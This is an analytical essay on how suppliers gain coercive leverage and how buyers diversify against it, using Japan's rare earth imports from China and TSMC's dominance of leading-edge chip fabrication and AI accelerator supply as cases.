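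He also devised an early version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier scores 10,000 and ten equal ones score 1,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated it for the stages of the AI supply chain and found 10,000 for leading-edge lithography, 8,100 for advanced packaging and 1,410 for cloud platforms. These scores are a good guide to where suppliers might have leverage, but they don't measure how easily a buyer could do without the largest supplier.

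### Hubs, and who has authority over them

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that looking only at pairs of trading partners misses the power a state gets from authority over a network's hubs. Many global networks run through a few hubs because each newcomer does best by joining where the others already are. A state with authority over a hub can shut others out of the network (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

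Their main example is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s a large New York bank was developing its own messaging system, and European banks and American competitors worried about depending on it. They built SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels. It was so successful that it became the kind of chokepoint the banks had wanted to avoid. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the European Union, under American pressure, had already used it to cut off Iranian banks.

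A state needs more than a hub on its territory to exclude other countries from a network. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States could collect a great deal of information from internet companies under its jurisdiction but lacked the legal institutions to make them exclude other countries. Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. Oil is hard to use this way because the market has many sellers and no single point of control.

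For a buyer, then, a second source that answers to the same government as the first does nothing to weaken that government's threats.

### How much a supplier's share matters

Three economists have turned these ideas into a model that yields numbers. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, governments first decide how much to subsidise home suppliers or restrict foreign ones. A dominant country, the hegemon, then threatens to withhold inputs from foreign firms unless they make payments, restrict trade or grant political concessions. Firms comply if complying leaves them at least as well off as refusing. The hegemon's power is the gap between the two outcomes:

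power = log(profit with the hegemon's inputs) − log(profit without them)

Measuring that gap requires an estimate of how costly it would be to manage without a supplier. Trade economists have a standard formula for this. Let s be the supplier's share of what the buyer spends on an input. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one supplier's product with another's. If σ is 3, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price reduces the relative quantity it sells by about 3%. When σ is greater than 1:

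unit cost after losing the supplier ÷ unit cost before = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The formula follows from assuming that σ is the same at every combination of quantities. Then the unit cost raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing a supplier with share s leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum, and raising that fraction to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the formula. The cost rises even though the remaining suppliers charge the same prices, because their products are imperfect substitutes and the buyer must rely on them more.

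| Share of the lost supplier | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 2.51 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 70% | 3.33 | 1.83 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.41 | 1.15 |

When σ is 3, losing a supplier that has 90% of the business raises the unit cost by 216%. If the buyer first cuts that share to 70%, the increase is 83%, and at 50% it is 41%. The first 20-point reduction therefore removes more than three times as much of the threatened cost increase as the second. A supply chain is fully protected against accidents only when every stage has a backup, but a buyer with a limited budget can remove much of a supplier's leverage at one nearly monopolised stage by adding a small alternative there.

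Clayton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about finance. They take σ to be about 1.78 for financial services and 6 for other goods and services. If the United States and its allies supplied 80% of a country's foreign financial services instead of 90%, the formula's factor would fall from about 19 to about 8. For other goods and services, the same change would lower it only from 1.58 to 1.38. They argue that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market could let a small or medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure without becoming similarly dependent on the new provider.

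### When rivals cannot expand

These estimates rely on the remaining suppliers being able to sell as much as the buyer wants at their old prices. Suppose a buyer needs 100 units a month and gets 70 from one supplier and 30 from another. If σ is 3, the formula gives an 83% rise in unit cost when the buyer loses the larger supplier. But if the smaller supplier's plant can spare only 36 units a month, the buyer can't get more at any price. The harm over the next year could then be far greater than the formula predicts.

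Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates describe the medium run, after firms have had time to reorganise, and assume that the target is too small to affect world prices. The price assumption is reasonable when a hegemon singles out one small country, but much less so when a supplier cuts off many customers, who then all bid for the same spare output. The estimates also leave out indirect dependence, such as reliance on Chinese parts in goods imported from Vietnam.

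The shortage matters more than the price because many critical inputs cost little compared with what buyers make from them. Akimitsu argues that even a steep rise in the price of such an input hardly changes the cost of the final product, so the danger is losing the input. For example, trebling the price of a part that accounts for 2% of a product's cost adds only 4% to that cost, but without the part the manufacturer may have no product to sell.

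Market share can therefore be a poor measure of how much an alternative source weakens a supplier's threat. A rival with 5% of sales and a large idle plant may help the buyer more than one with 30% of sales and a full plant. When buyers are queuing for chips, most rivals' plants are probably full.

### Adding substitutes and adding vetoes

A second supplier that does the same job weakens the first one's threats. Dispersion can also mean dividing successive jobs among more firms or countries, which has the opposite effect on leverage. If one country makes, packages and hosts all the chips a foreign buyer uses, the buyer has one government to worry about. If packaging then moves to a second country and hosting to a third, and each is the only source for its stage, any of the three can stop the supply, even though production is more widely spread.

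| How countries hold the three stages | Who can stop supply |
|---|---|
| One country holds all three | That country |
| Three countries hold one stage each | Any one of the three |
| Two countries each hold all three | Only the two acting together |

Only the last arrangement makes coercion difficult, because both countries would have to agree to refuse supply, and each could profit by selling when the other refuses. A government that pays for a new packaging plant at home needs to know which arrangement it is creating. If the old plant abroad stays open and can do the same work, the new one removes a veto. If the new plant replaces the old one, the veto only moves from one country to another. If a country takes over one of two consecutive stages that previously had the same owner, the buyer faces an additional veto.

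Even when nobody makes threats, a chain of separate monopolists produces less and charges more than a single firm that owns the whole chain. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed this in 1950. Suppose production costs nothing, and customers would take 100 units for free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. A single monopolist charges $50 and sells 50 units. With two monopolists in succession, the first charges the second $50 per unit, the second charges customers $75, and customers buy only 25 units. Together the two firms earn $1,875, compared with $2,500 for the single monopolist. Customers are worse off too, because each firm adds its margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result.

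Political demands can accumulate in the same way. The manufacturer that would lose $80 million without its supplies can concede at most $80 million in total, however many vetoes it faces. But three governments can each make demands without regard to the others, and their demands may conflict. One might insist that the manufacturer stop selling to a particular country, while another wants that country's market kept open.

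However, mutual dependence may make countries more cautious about withholding supplies. A country that only packages chips has no work if another country withholds the processors, and the processor maker has few sales if nobody packages them. Mutual dependence is less reassuring when one government cares far more about the political dispute than about the lost business, which is often when governments threaten to withhold supplies.

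### What refusal costs the supplier

A supplier that carries out a threat to cut off a buyer loses the sale and may lose the trust of other customers. Refusing to sell costs it almost nothing if the buyer takes 5% of its output and other customers are waiting, but it may have to close plants if the buyer takes half. Buyers can therefore gain protection by purchasing jointly or by controlling something the supplier needs.

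A buyer that moves half of its orders elsewhere has less to lose if the original supplier refuses to sell, but the supplier also has less to lose by refusing, because it now earns less from that buyer. This complicates the case for diversification. An alternative supplier that is ready but unused avoids the problem, since it improves the buyer's position without reducing what the original supplier stands to lose. The drawback is the cost of keeping an idle plant ready to fill a large order.

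The supplier can also try to stop a second source from growing. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon may subsidise its own producers to make their inputs cheap on world markets, or demand that customers use less of their own domestic product. Buyers benefit from lower prices while they last, but those prices may bankrupt a second source with higher costs. To prevent that, buyers may have to sign long contracts or guarantee a minimum price, and pay more than their competitors for years.

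Another response is to punish those who switch. Under secondary sanctions, foreign firms must comply or lose access to the hegemon's network. *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, by the same three economists, traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate relationships. A country could, for example, threaten a firm's access to banks because of where the firm buys its machines. A hegemon may also find firms easier to pressure than governments. As Clayton and colleagues note in a paper on the choice of targets, it can exploit the difference between what a firm loses by making a concession and what the hegemon gains. A firm might give up a research partnership that its government values far more than the firm does.

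Restraint may serve the supplier better than any of these. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns payment systems, every country cuts itself off entirely from the hegemon's system, and all of them end up worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defence against it. The result is this extreme because the hegemon demands so much that complying leaves a country no better off than refusing, so each country cares only about how well it would do alone. If the hegemon can commit itself to demanding less, for instance by submitting to international rules, other countries keep some of the gains from staying connected, so they stay in its network and keep depending on it. The model has only one hegemon, however, so it doesn't cover how several countries with vetoes over one supply chain would behave.

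### Japan's rare earths after 2010

Rare earths provide a rough test of the theory, because Japan started diversifying about fifteen years before China restricted its supplies again. They are seventeen metals that manufacturers use in small quantities, especially in strong magnets for motors. Light rare earths such as neodymium make up most of the tonnage, while heavy ones such as dysprosium help magnets keep working at high temperatures. Producers must separate and refine the ore before anyone can make metal or magnets from it.

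In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. China then suspended exports of rare earths to Japan, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026), though the Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the boat's captain later that month, but it was also under diplomatic pressure, so it is hard to know how much effect the suspension had.

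The lasting effect was that Japan looked for other suppliers. A trade ministry official put together a package worth a little over $1 billion, and told The New York Times (*How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*) that critics had accused him of asking for far too much. In 2011 the trading house Sojitz and JOGMEC, the state agency for mineral supplies, invested in the Australian mining company Lynas. They also signed an exclusive deal to sell its light rare earths in Japan. JOGMEC built up stockpiles too, and in 2025 it helped finance a refiner in France.

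China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from 90% to about 60%, or to 58% in 2024 according to Caixin Global (2026). With σ at 3, the fall to 58% would reduce the cost increase from losing China by three quarters, from 216% to 54%. The elasticity is only illustrative, and the import share is uncertain too. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China's latest rare earth export restrictions* gives a share of 80%, perhaps because the firm counts different products or a different year. At 80%, the threatened increase would be 124%, a little over two fifths below the original 216%. Other suppliers also remained small in January 2026, when Vietnam came second to China with about 221 tonnes and France third with 79, according to *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports*, though the volumes vary a lot from month to month.

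Diversification was most successful with the light rare earths. Kitco's *Japan’s Sojitz begins importing heavy rare earths from Australia* (2025) cites Sojitz as saying that it had more than 70% of neodymium sales in Japan by October 2025. The first heavy rare earths from Lynas arrived only then, and Benchmark Mineral Intelligence estimates that China still refines over 99% of heavy rare earths.

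An overall import share can hide this. If heavy rare earths made up 5% of Japan's rare earth imports, and China supplied 99% of those and 56% of the rest, China's overall share would be 58%. Japan would seem well diversified, but any factory that needed dysprosium would still have one supplier.

### The controls of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for products that contain them, such as magnets. Its magnet exports to all countries fell at first, and in May they were 74.3% lower than a year earlier, at 1,239 tonnes, according to S&P Global.

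Magnet exports then recovered. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, finds that the controls did little to reduce them over the full year. British companies mostly faced delays rather than a complete loss of supply. But exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which it suspended for a year after a truce with the United States.

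The difference between magnets and oxides makes sense as a supplier's strategy. China encourages its companies to export finished magnets, which earn more than the raw materials and keep foreign manufacturers as customers. Japanese competitors such as TDK and Shin-Etsu Chemical need the oxides to make their own magnets, so withholding oxides weakens a second source of magnets. Sanderson also observes that the licences let China see more of where its rare earths go, which is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

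China tightened its rules for Japan specifically in January 2026, during a diplomatic dispute. It did not say which goods the restrictions covered, according to Chavez (2026), *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*. This vagueness may add to the pressure, since a company that doesn't know whether it will get a licence has to plan for a refusal. In June China added 20 Japanese organisations to its export control list and put another 20 on a watch list, according to Liu, Ding and Xing (2026), *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*. Exports of several critical minerals to Japan, mainly ones for the defence industry, had stalled, according to recent Chinese trade data reported in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

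Japan imported only 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and none from China in four of the six months. Its imports of yttrium, another restricted metal, fell by 74% to 204 tonnes. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, uses these figures in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) to argue that China is hard to replace. The figures come from Japan's finance ministry by way of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, so there is little reason to doubt them. By October the Financial Times was reporting that Japan had asked the United States to urge China to relax the restrictions, because it might run short of yttrium.

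Fifteen years of diversification had evidently not removed China's ability to cause real difficulty by restricting a few hundred tonnes of material. It is less clear that this gave China much influence over Japanese policy. China was still adding companies to its lists in June, which suggests that Japan had not conceded what China wanted. According to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026), China's foreign ministry also said the purpose was to prevent Japan's "remilitarization". If the aim is to keep materials from Japanese arms makers, there may be no concession that would restore supplies. In that case, a second source kept ready only for bargaining is not enough, because the buyer needs the material itself.

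In March 2026 Japan secured 75% of Lynas's heavy rare earth oxide output, along with 5,000 tonnes a year of light rare earths. Laneford reports that the agreement runs to 2038 and includes a floor price, which should protect Lynas if China cuts its prices. Other countries are left to share the remaining quarter of the heavy output, so Japan's second source is of limited use to them.

China imports heavy rare earths from Myanmar, and Sanderson considers this a strategic vulnerability for China. Myanmar's mines and China's refineries are successive stages, so trouble at either could interrupt supplies to Japan. Japan is also backing a project in Brazil, where the state government wants processing plants as well as mines. According to a Lowy Institute analysis, diversification will be incomplete without processing capacity outside China. If a Brazilian mine sent its ore to China for refining,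 Japan would have another source of ore, but China could still block supplies.

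## Chip fabrication

Japan had fifteen years to find other suppliers for a few metals and still ran short of some. Chip fabrication is harder to duplicate than a metal supply. A new source needs a plant that costs about $20 billion, years of practice running it, and customers willing to redesign their chips for it.

### TSMC's share and Taiwan's

The research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) gives revenues of about $40.2 billion for TSMC, $3.26 billion for Samsung's second-placed foundry business (5.9%), and just over $3 billion for China's SMIC (5.4%). TSMC's revenue grew by 12% from the previous quarter, or about $4.3 billion, which is more than Samsung's entire foundry revenue for the quarter.

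These shares include chips for cars and household goods, which many foundries can make. TSMC's position is stronger at the leading edge, where it makes the Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators that frontier developers mostly use. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, says of the CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators for AI that "all of them are in TSMC". This slightly overstates TSMC's share, since Intel makes many server CPUs itself.

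Most of this work happens in Taiwan. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any feature of the chip. TSMC makes chips with its two newest processes, 3 and 2 nanometres, in volume only in Taiwan. These chips brought in 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张's Chinese transcript of its October earnings call, in *台积电法说会*. The consultancy BCG and the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in 2022, and would still have 47% in 2032.

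The stages before and after fabrication are also concentrated. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost more than $200 million each, and it relies on one German company for the mirrors and another for the lasers. Every leading-edge foundry outside China uses these machines, so adding a foundry doesn't protect buyers against trouble at ASML. Advanced packaging is currently the tighter limit. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The company is adding much of the new capacity in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes sugarcane fields there turning into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

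### Why fabrication concentrates

The most obvious obstacle to competing with TSMC is money. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on twelve facilities in Arizona, an average of about $22 billion each. It expects to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026, while Samsung's foundry business has annual revenue of about $13 billion at its second-quarter rate. Samsung can also draw on profits from its memory chips, but a company without another business of that size could hardly keep up.

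A plant also has to learn. Yield is the fraction of chips on a wafer that work, and it depends on the number of defects and the size of the chip. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

| Defects per square centimetre | Phone chip of 1 cm² | AI processor of 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |

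Real yields of AI processors are higher, because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with the faulty parts switched off. Even so, a foundry with twice as many defects as its rival may be acceptable for phone chips but very poor for AI processors. Engineers find the causes of defects by running many wafers, so the foundry with the most orders usually learns fastest, which brings it more orders.

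A low yield does more harm by reducing the supply of processors than by raising their cost. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large processors. At a 45% yield it gives 27 good ones at about $740 each, and at 20% it gives 12 at about $1,670. An accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so its designer could afford the difference. But the second foundry delivers fewer than half as many processors from the same number of wafers, when wafers are scarce.

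Fabs also benefit from being near one another. Chemical suppliers, repair crews and experienced engineers gather where the fabs are. TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and shifting orders among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, which is presumably easier when the lines are close together than when a fab is isolated.

### Moving a design to another foundry

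Engineers can reuse most of a chip's logical design at another foundry, but not its physical layout. The layout follows the design rules of one manufacturing process, such as the minimum distance between wires, and contains ready-made blocks for memory and data links that work only on that process. To move the chip, engineers have to replace these blocks, redo the layout and recheck speed and heat. Then they order new masks, the stencils for lithography, and make test chips to check the new version's reliability.

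Wei told analysts that switching foundries takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in customers believing this, and his estimate includes the time needed to prepare capacity and raise production. Redesigning a chip for a working process at a foundry with spare capacity would probably take one or two years. The consultancy IBS estimated the full cost of designing a 5-nanometre chip, including software, at roughly $540 million. Moving an existing design should cost less, and a company selling billions of dollars' worth of accelerators could afford it.

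Time is the harder constraint. Nvidia releases new accelerators about once a year, so a version that comes out of the second foundry eighteen months late is already outdated. The designer would have to prepare both versions from the start. Tesla chose to do this with AI5, a chip mainly for its cars and robots. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions because each translates the design into a physical layout differently. He said the aim was for Tesla's software to run identically on both. This approach requires two layout teams' work for one product, and most of that work does not improve performance.

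### Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020. In November 2024, when the company planned to invest $65 billion, the US government awarded it $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. A federal tax credit is probably worth more. It covers 35% of eligible spending on plant and equipment, up from 25% before 2026, so $100 billion of such spending would earn a credit of $35 billion.

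TSMC's Arizona investment plan grew to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to the US trade and investment deal with Taiwan, while TSMC emphasises demand from American customers. Both explanations are probably right, but the deal illustrates how a buyer's government can use its own leverage to get a second site. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, President Trump gave the total as $365 billion, and TSMC corrected it to $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

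TSMC plans to have ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona, according to *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (Arizona Commerce Authority, 2026). One fab is making chips so far. The dates below for installing equipment and preparing sites come from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and most of the rest come from GeekRadar.

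| Arizona plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing equipment; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and its successor A16 | Equipment from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation under way in July 2026 |
| Fifth fab | A more advanced process, not yet named | Construction began in December 2026; no production date |
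| First packaging plant | – | Early construction |

The first fab has done better than many people expected. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports yields comparable to those in Taiwan, and the fab now contributes to TSMC's profits. The second fab is behind its original schedule. In December 2022, TSMC expected it to make 3-nanometre chips in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that the date later slipped to 2028, and that TSMC brought it forward after American customers pressed for earlier production. The October forecast was for the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years after TSMC began making such chips in Taiwan.

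Apple expects the first fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. If the chips average a square centimetre, they need roughly 15,000 wafers a month, which is probably a large part of what one fab can make. Little of Arizona's capacity is therefore idle. In an emergency, an AI company could get wafers there only if TSMC or the US government took them away from Apple or another customer.

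TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost 50% more than in Taiwan. Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said in 2025 that her company's Arizona chips cost 5% to 20% more. TSMC expects new overseas fabs, including those in Japan, to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in later years. Its forecasts imply revenue of about $176 billion in 2026. Two points of that revenue is about $3.5 billion, and four points is about $7 billion. TSMC can afford this cost of geographic dispersion because its gross margin is 66%.

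Accelerators still can't be made entirely in Arizona. When the first fab there made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators in October 2025, the processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's first packaging plants in Arizona should start operating by 2028, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), and the packaging company Amkor has a similar date for its own plant nearby. Until then, if Taiwan were blockaded, few other plants could package the processors made in Arizona.

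TSMC plans to build thirteen new fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. The share of chips made elsewhere may well rise, because Taiwan now makes nearly all of them, but Taiwan's own capacity is growing too.

### Another site and another company

A TSMC fab in Arizona and a rival's fab both count as second sources, but they protect a buyer against different things.

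| What goes wrong | TSMC fab in Arizona | Rival's fab outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or blockade in Taiwan | Helps, if packaging is available | Helps, if the chip has a second design |
| TSMC raises prices or favours another customer | No help | Helps, if the rival has room |
| A fault in TSMC's process | Little help if both sites use it | Helps |
| ASML stops deliveries | No help | No help |

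Earthquakes have so far done less harm to chip production in Taiwan than the fabs' location would suggest. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70% of its fab equipment within ten hours. The risk of a blockade of Taiwan is a better reason for having a site in Arizona, because a blockade could last for months and repair crews could not end it.

A second TSMC site does not limit what TSMC can charge. Supply chain sources in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describe the company as increasingly explicit about its bargaining power. When an analyst asked what gross margin TSMC should have, Wei replied, "The higher, the better, of course." TSMC has still used its power with some restraint. Wei said in July that he would not raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it.

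TSMC also sends people to check how far its customers' customers have got with their data centres, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. This is sensible when chips are scarce, but a buyer who wants a few months' reserve in case TSMC's supply is interrupted may have to justify it to TSMC.

The same distinction applies to Terafab, a chip plant that Musk plans to build. A new manufacturer there could compete with TSMC. In October, Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity, but would have to operate any plant it used. If the talks succeed on those terms, buyers may get another site without gaining another supplier.

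### Samsung and Intel

Samsung is the only company besides TSMC that has made leading-edge chips for a wide range of customers. Its largest known AI order is a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, announced in July 2025 and running to 2033, to make a successor to the AI5 chip in Texas. That averages about $2 billion a year, a little over 1% of TSMC's revenue in 2026. Korean press reports in late 2025 put the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process at 50–60%. Foundries rarely publish yield figures, which are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the chip.

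Samsung's foundry revenue grew by only 1.8% in the second quarter of 2026, and its market share fell. According to 蘇, the growth came from higher prices for its advanced processes and from orders for base dies, the chips at the bottom of a stack of high-bandwidth memory. Making base dies for AI hardware doesn't show that Samsung could take over production of an Nvidia processor. The price increases also suggest that Samsung has little idle advanced capacity.

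Intel is better located for American buyers but has a weaker record with outside customers. It makes its most advanced chips in Arizona, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025. Almost all of Intel's foundry revenue that year came from its own products. Its finance chief said in October 2025 that yields on its newest process, 18A, were high enough to supply those products but too low for normal profit margins. Intel's main plant is in the Phoenix area, as is TSMC's Arizona plant, so they share a desert climate and a strained regional water supply.

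Packaging looks more promising for dispersal. Analysts on TSMC's July call reported growing interest in EMIB-T, an Intel technology that joins processors and memory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he hoped it would succeed, because more packaging capacity elsewhere helps TSMC sell more wafers. A supplier has no reason to hold back a second source when a shortage at that stage limits its own sales. Buyers would be better protected because a processor made in Arizona could be finished without being sent to Taiwan, but they would still depend on TSMC for the processor itself.

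For now, neither company could replace TSMC for frontier accelerators, but they could supply some buyers who had prepared a second design and reserved capacity years ahead. Having that option helps buyers somewhat in negotiations with TSMC, and analysts said in July that several American companies were talking to both companies. But TSMC expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, and a customer who threatens to leave has little leverage while others are queuing.

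### What losing Taiwan's output would cost

*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimated that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and a blockade about half as much. Much of the damage in a war would come from lost trade, sanctions and financial panic, which fabs elsewhere wouldn't prevent. Both estimates predate most of the growth in AI spending, so the part due to chips is probably larger now.

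These figures allow a rough test of whether the overseas fabs are worth their cost. At a 1% yearly chance of a blockade, a yearly cost of $3.5 billion is worthwhile if the fabs would save at least $350 billion in a blockade, about a fifth of Rhodium's figure for chip users. One fab making 4-nanometre chips couldn't save that much, but the completed Arizona site might. TSMC would receive only a small part of the benefit, since most would go to the companies that use the chips and to their customers. This is a fair argument for some subsidy, though it doesn't show how large the subsidy should be.

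### Helium and gas from the Gulf

The 2026 war in the Gulf disrupted the supply of helium, a dependency that a list of foundries would not reveal. Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching, and few other gases work as well. Producers separate it from natural gas, and Qatar normally supplies about a third of the world's helium. After Iranian attacks in March 2026, Qatar stopped liquefying gas, and its helium production stopped too. South Korea had been buying about two thirds of its helium from Qatar, so Samsung, the obvious backup to TSMC, was exposed to the same loss.

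Taiwan's electricity supply was a second problem, because Taiwan generates nearly half of its power from imported gas and stores only about eleven days' worth. About a third of that gas came from Qatar. Helium is also hard to store for long, because liquid helium slowly boils away even in insulated containers.

Despite the war, TSMC's wafer shipments rose between April and June, and its 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines ran full, as 蘇 reports. Chipmakers probably got enough helium because it is a tiny part of a chip's cost, which let them outbid other users, and because they could recycle some and buy more from the United States. Gas buyers could likewise look for cargoes elsewhere. In a blockade of Taiwan, however, paying more would not bring the ships in.

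### The silicon shield

Taiwan has a reason to dislike dispersion. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" with his 2001 book of that title, which argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because a war would deprive both China and the United States of things they need. China would hesitate to attack, and the United States would have a strong reason to help Taiwan if China attacked.

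The argument that Taiwan's chip fabs deter a Chinese invasion has become weaker. American export controls already deny Chinese buyers the best accelerators that TSMC makes, and Chinese foundries are expanding, so China has less to lose at the leading edge than it once did, though it still buys many other chips from Taiwan. China also claimed the island for decades before TSMC existed and did not invade, which suggests that the width of the strait and the US Navy deter it more than chips do. A Chinese government that cared mainly about hurting the United States might even see the fabs as a target.

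In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed strengthening the shield by having Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs unable to operate anyway, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad. If Chinese leaders believe him, they already expect that they couldn't capture a working industry, so the threat may add little deterrence.

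Chip production in Arizona mainly lowers what the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan. It hardly lowers what China would lose by attacking, because China could not expect to buy chips from Arizona during the war. People disagree about how this would affect American willingness to defend Taiwan. One view is that Americans would be less willing to fight for an island they no longer needed. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued the opposite in 2025, saying that the United States needed to make about half of its chips at home to be able to defend Taiwan. Lutnick was also trying to bring factories to America, but his point has some merit, because a country whose own industry would stop in the first month of a war has a strong reason to stay out of it.

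The shield will probably thin slowly. Trump has predicted that the United States will have 50% of the chip market. Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC had sixteen fabs and packaging plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, and that America could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Taiwanese officials have also said that TSMC's overseas plants must stay two generations behind its most advanced process at home. Under that rule, a chip designer that wants a second site outside Taiwan must use an older process or have its newest chip made only in Taiwan.

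## AI chips, memory and the software that ties buyers to them

Companies that design accelerators have little choice of manufacturer, but the developers who use accelerators can choose among several competing designs. Google has designed its own for over a decade, Amazon and AMD offer alternatives to Nvidia's, and the AI developer Anthropic uses chips from at least three of these companies. Buyers have already begun to disperse this stage of the supply chain, so there is some evidence of what dispersal costs them and how much it protects them.

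### Nvidia's share and its rivals

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, though they were only about half of the chips sold. Google's TPU chips provided nearly a fifth of capacity, based on ownership figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows a similar split in shipments for the last quarter of 2025.

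| Designer | Capacity shipped, last quarter of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, measured in 8-bit calculations per second. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory and software stability, so two chips with the same rating may not be equally useful.

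Nvidia's share has fallen, but by less than some charts show. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the other designers only from 2024. Nvidia's share in the database therefore starts at 100%, although Google had been using TPUs since 2015.

Google may only have kept pace with the AI chip market in 2026, although its shipments have grown quickly. Broadcom, which does the physical design of Google's TPUs and orders them from TSMC, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter. These provided 2 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The capacity that all designers ship each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, quarterly shipments would have grown from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to 9 million by the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share would still be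 22%.

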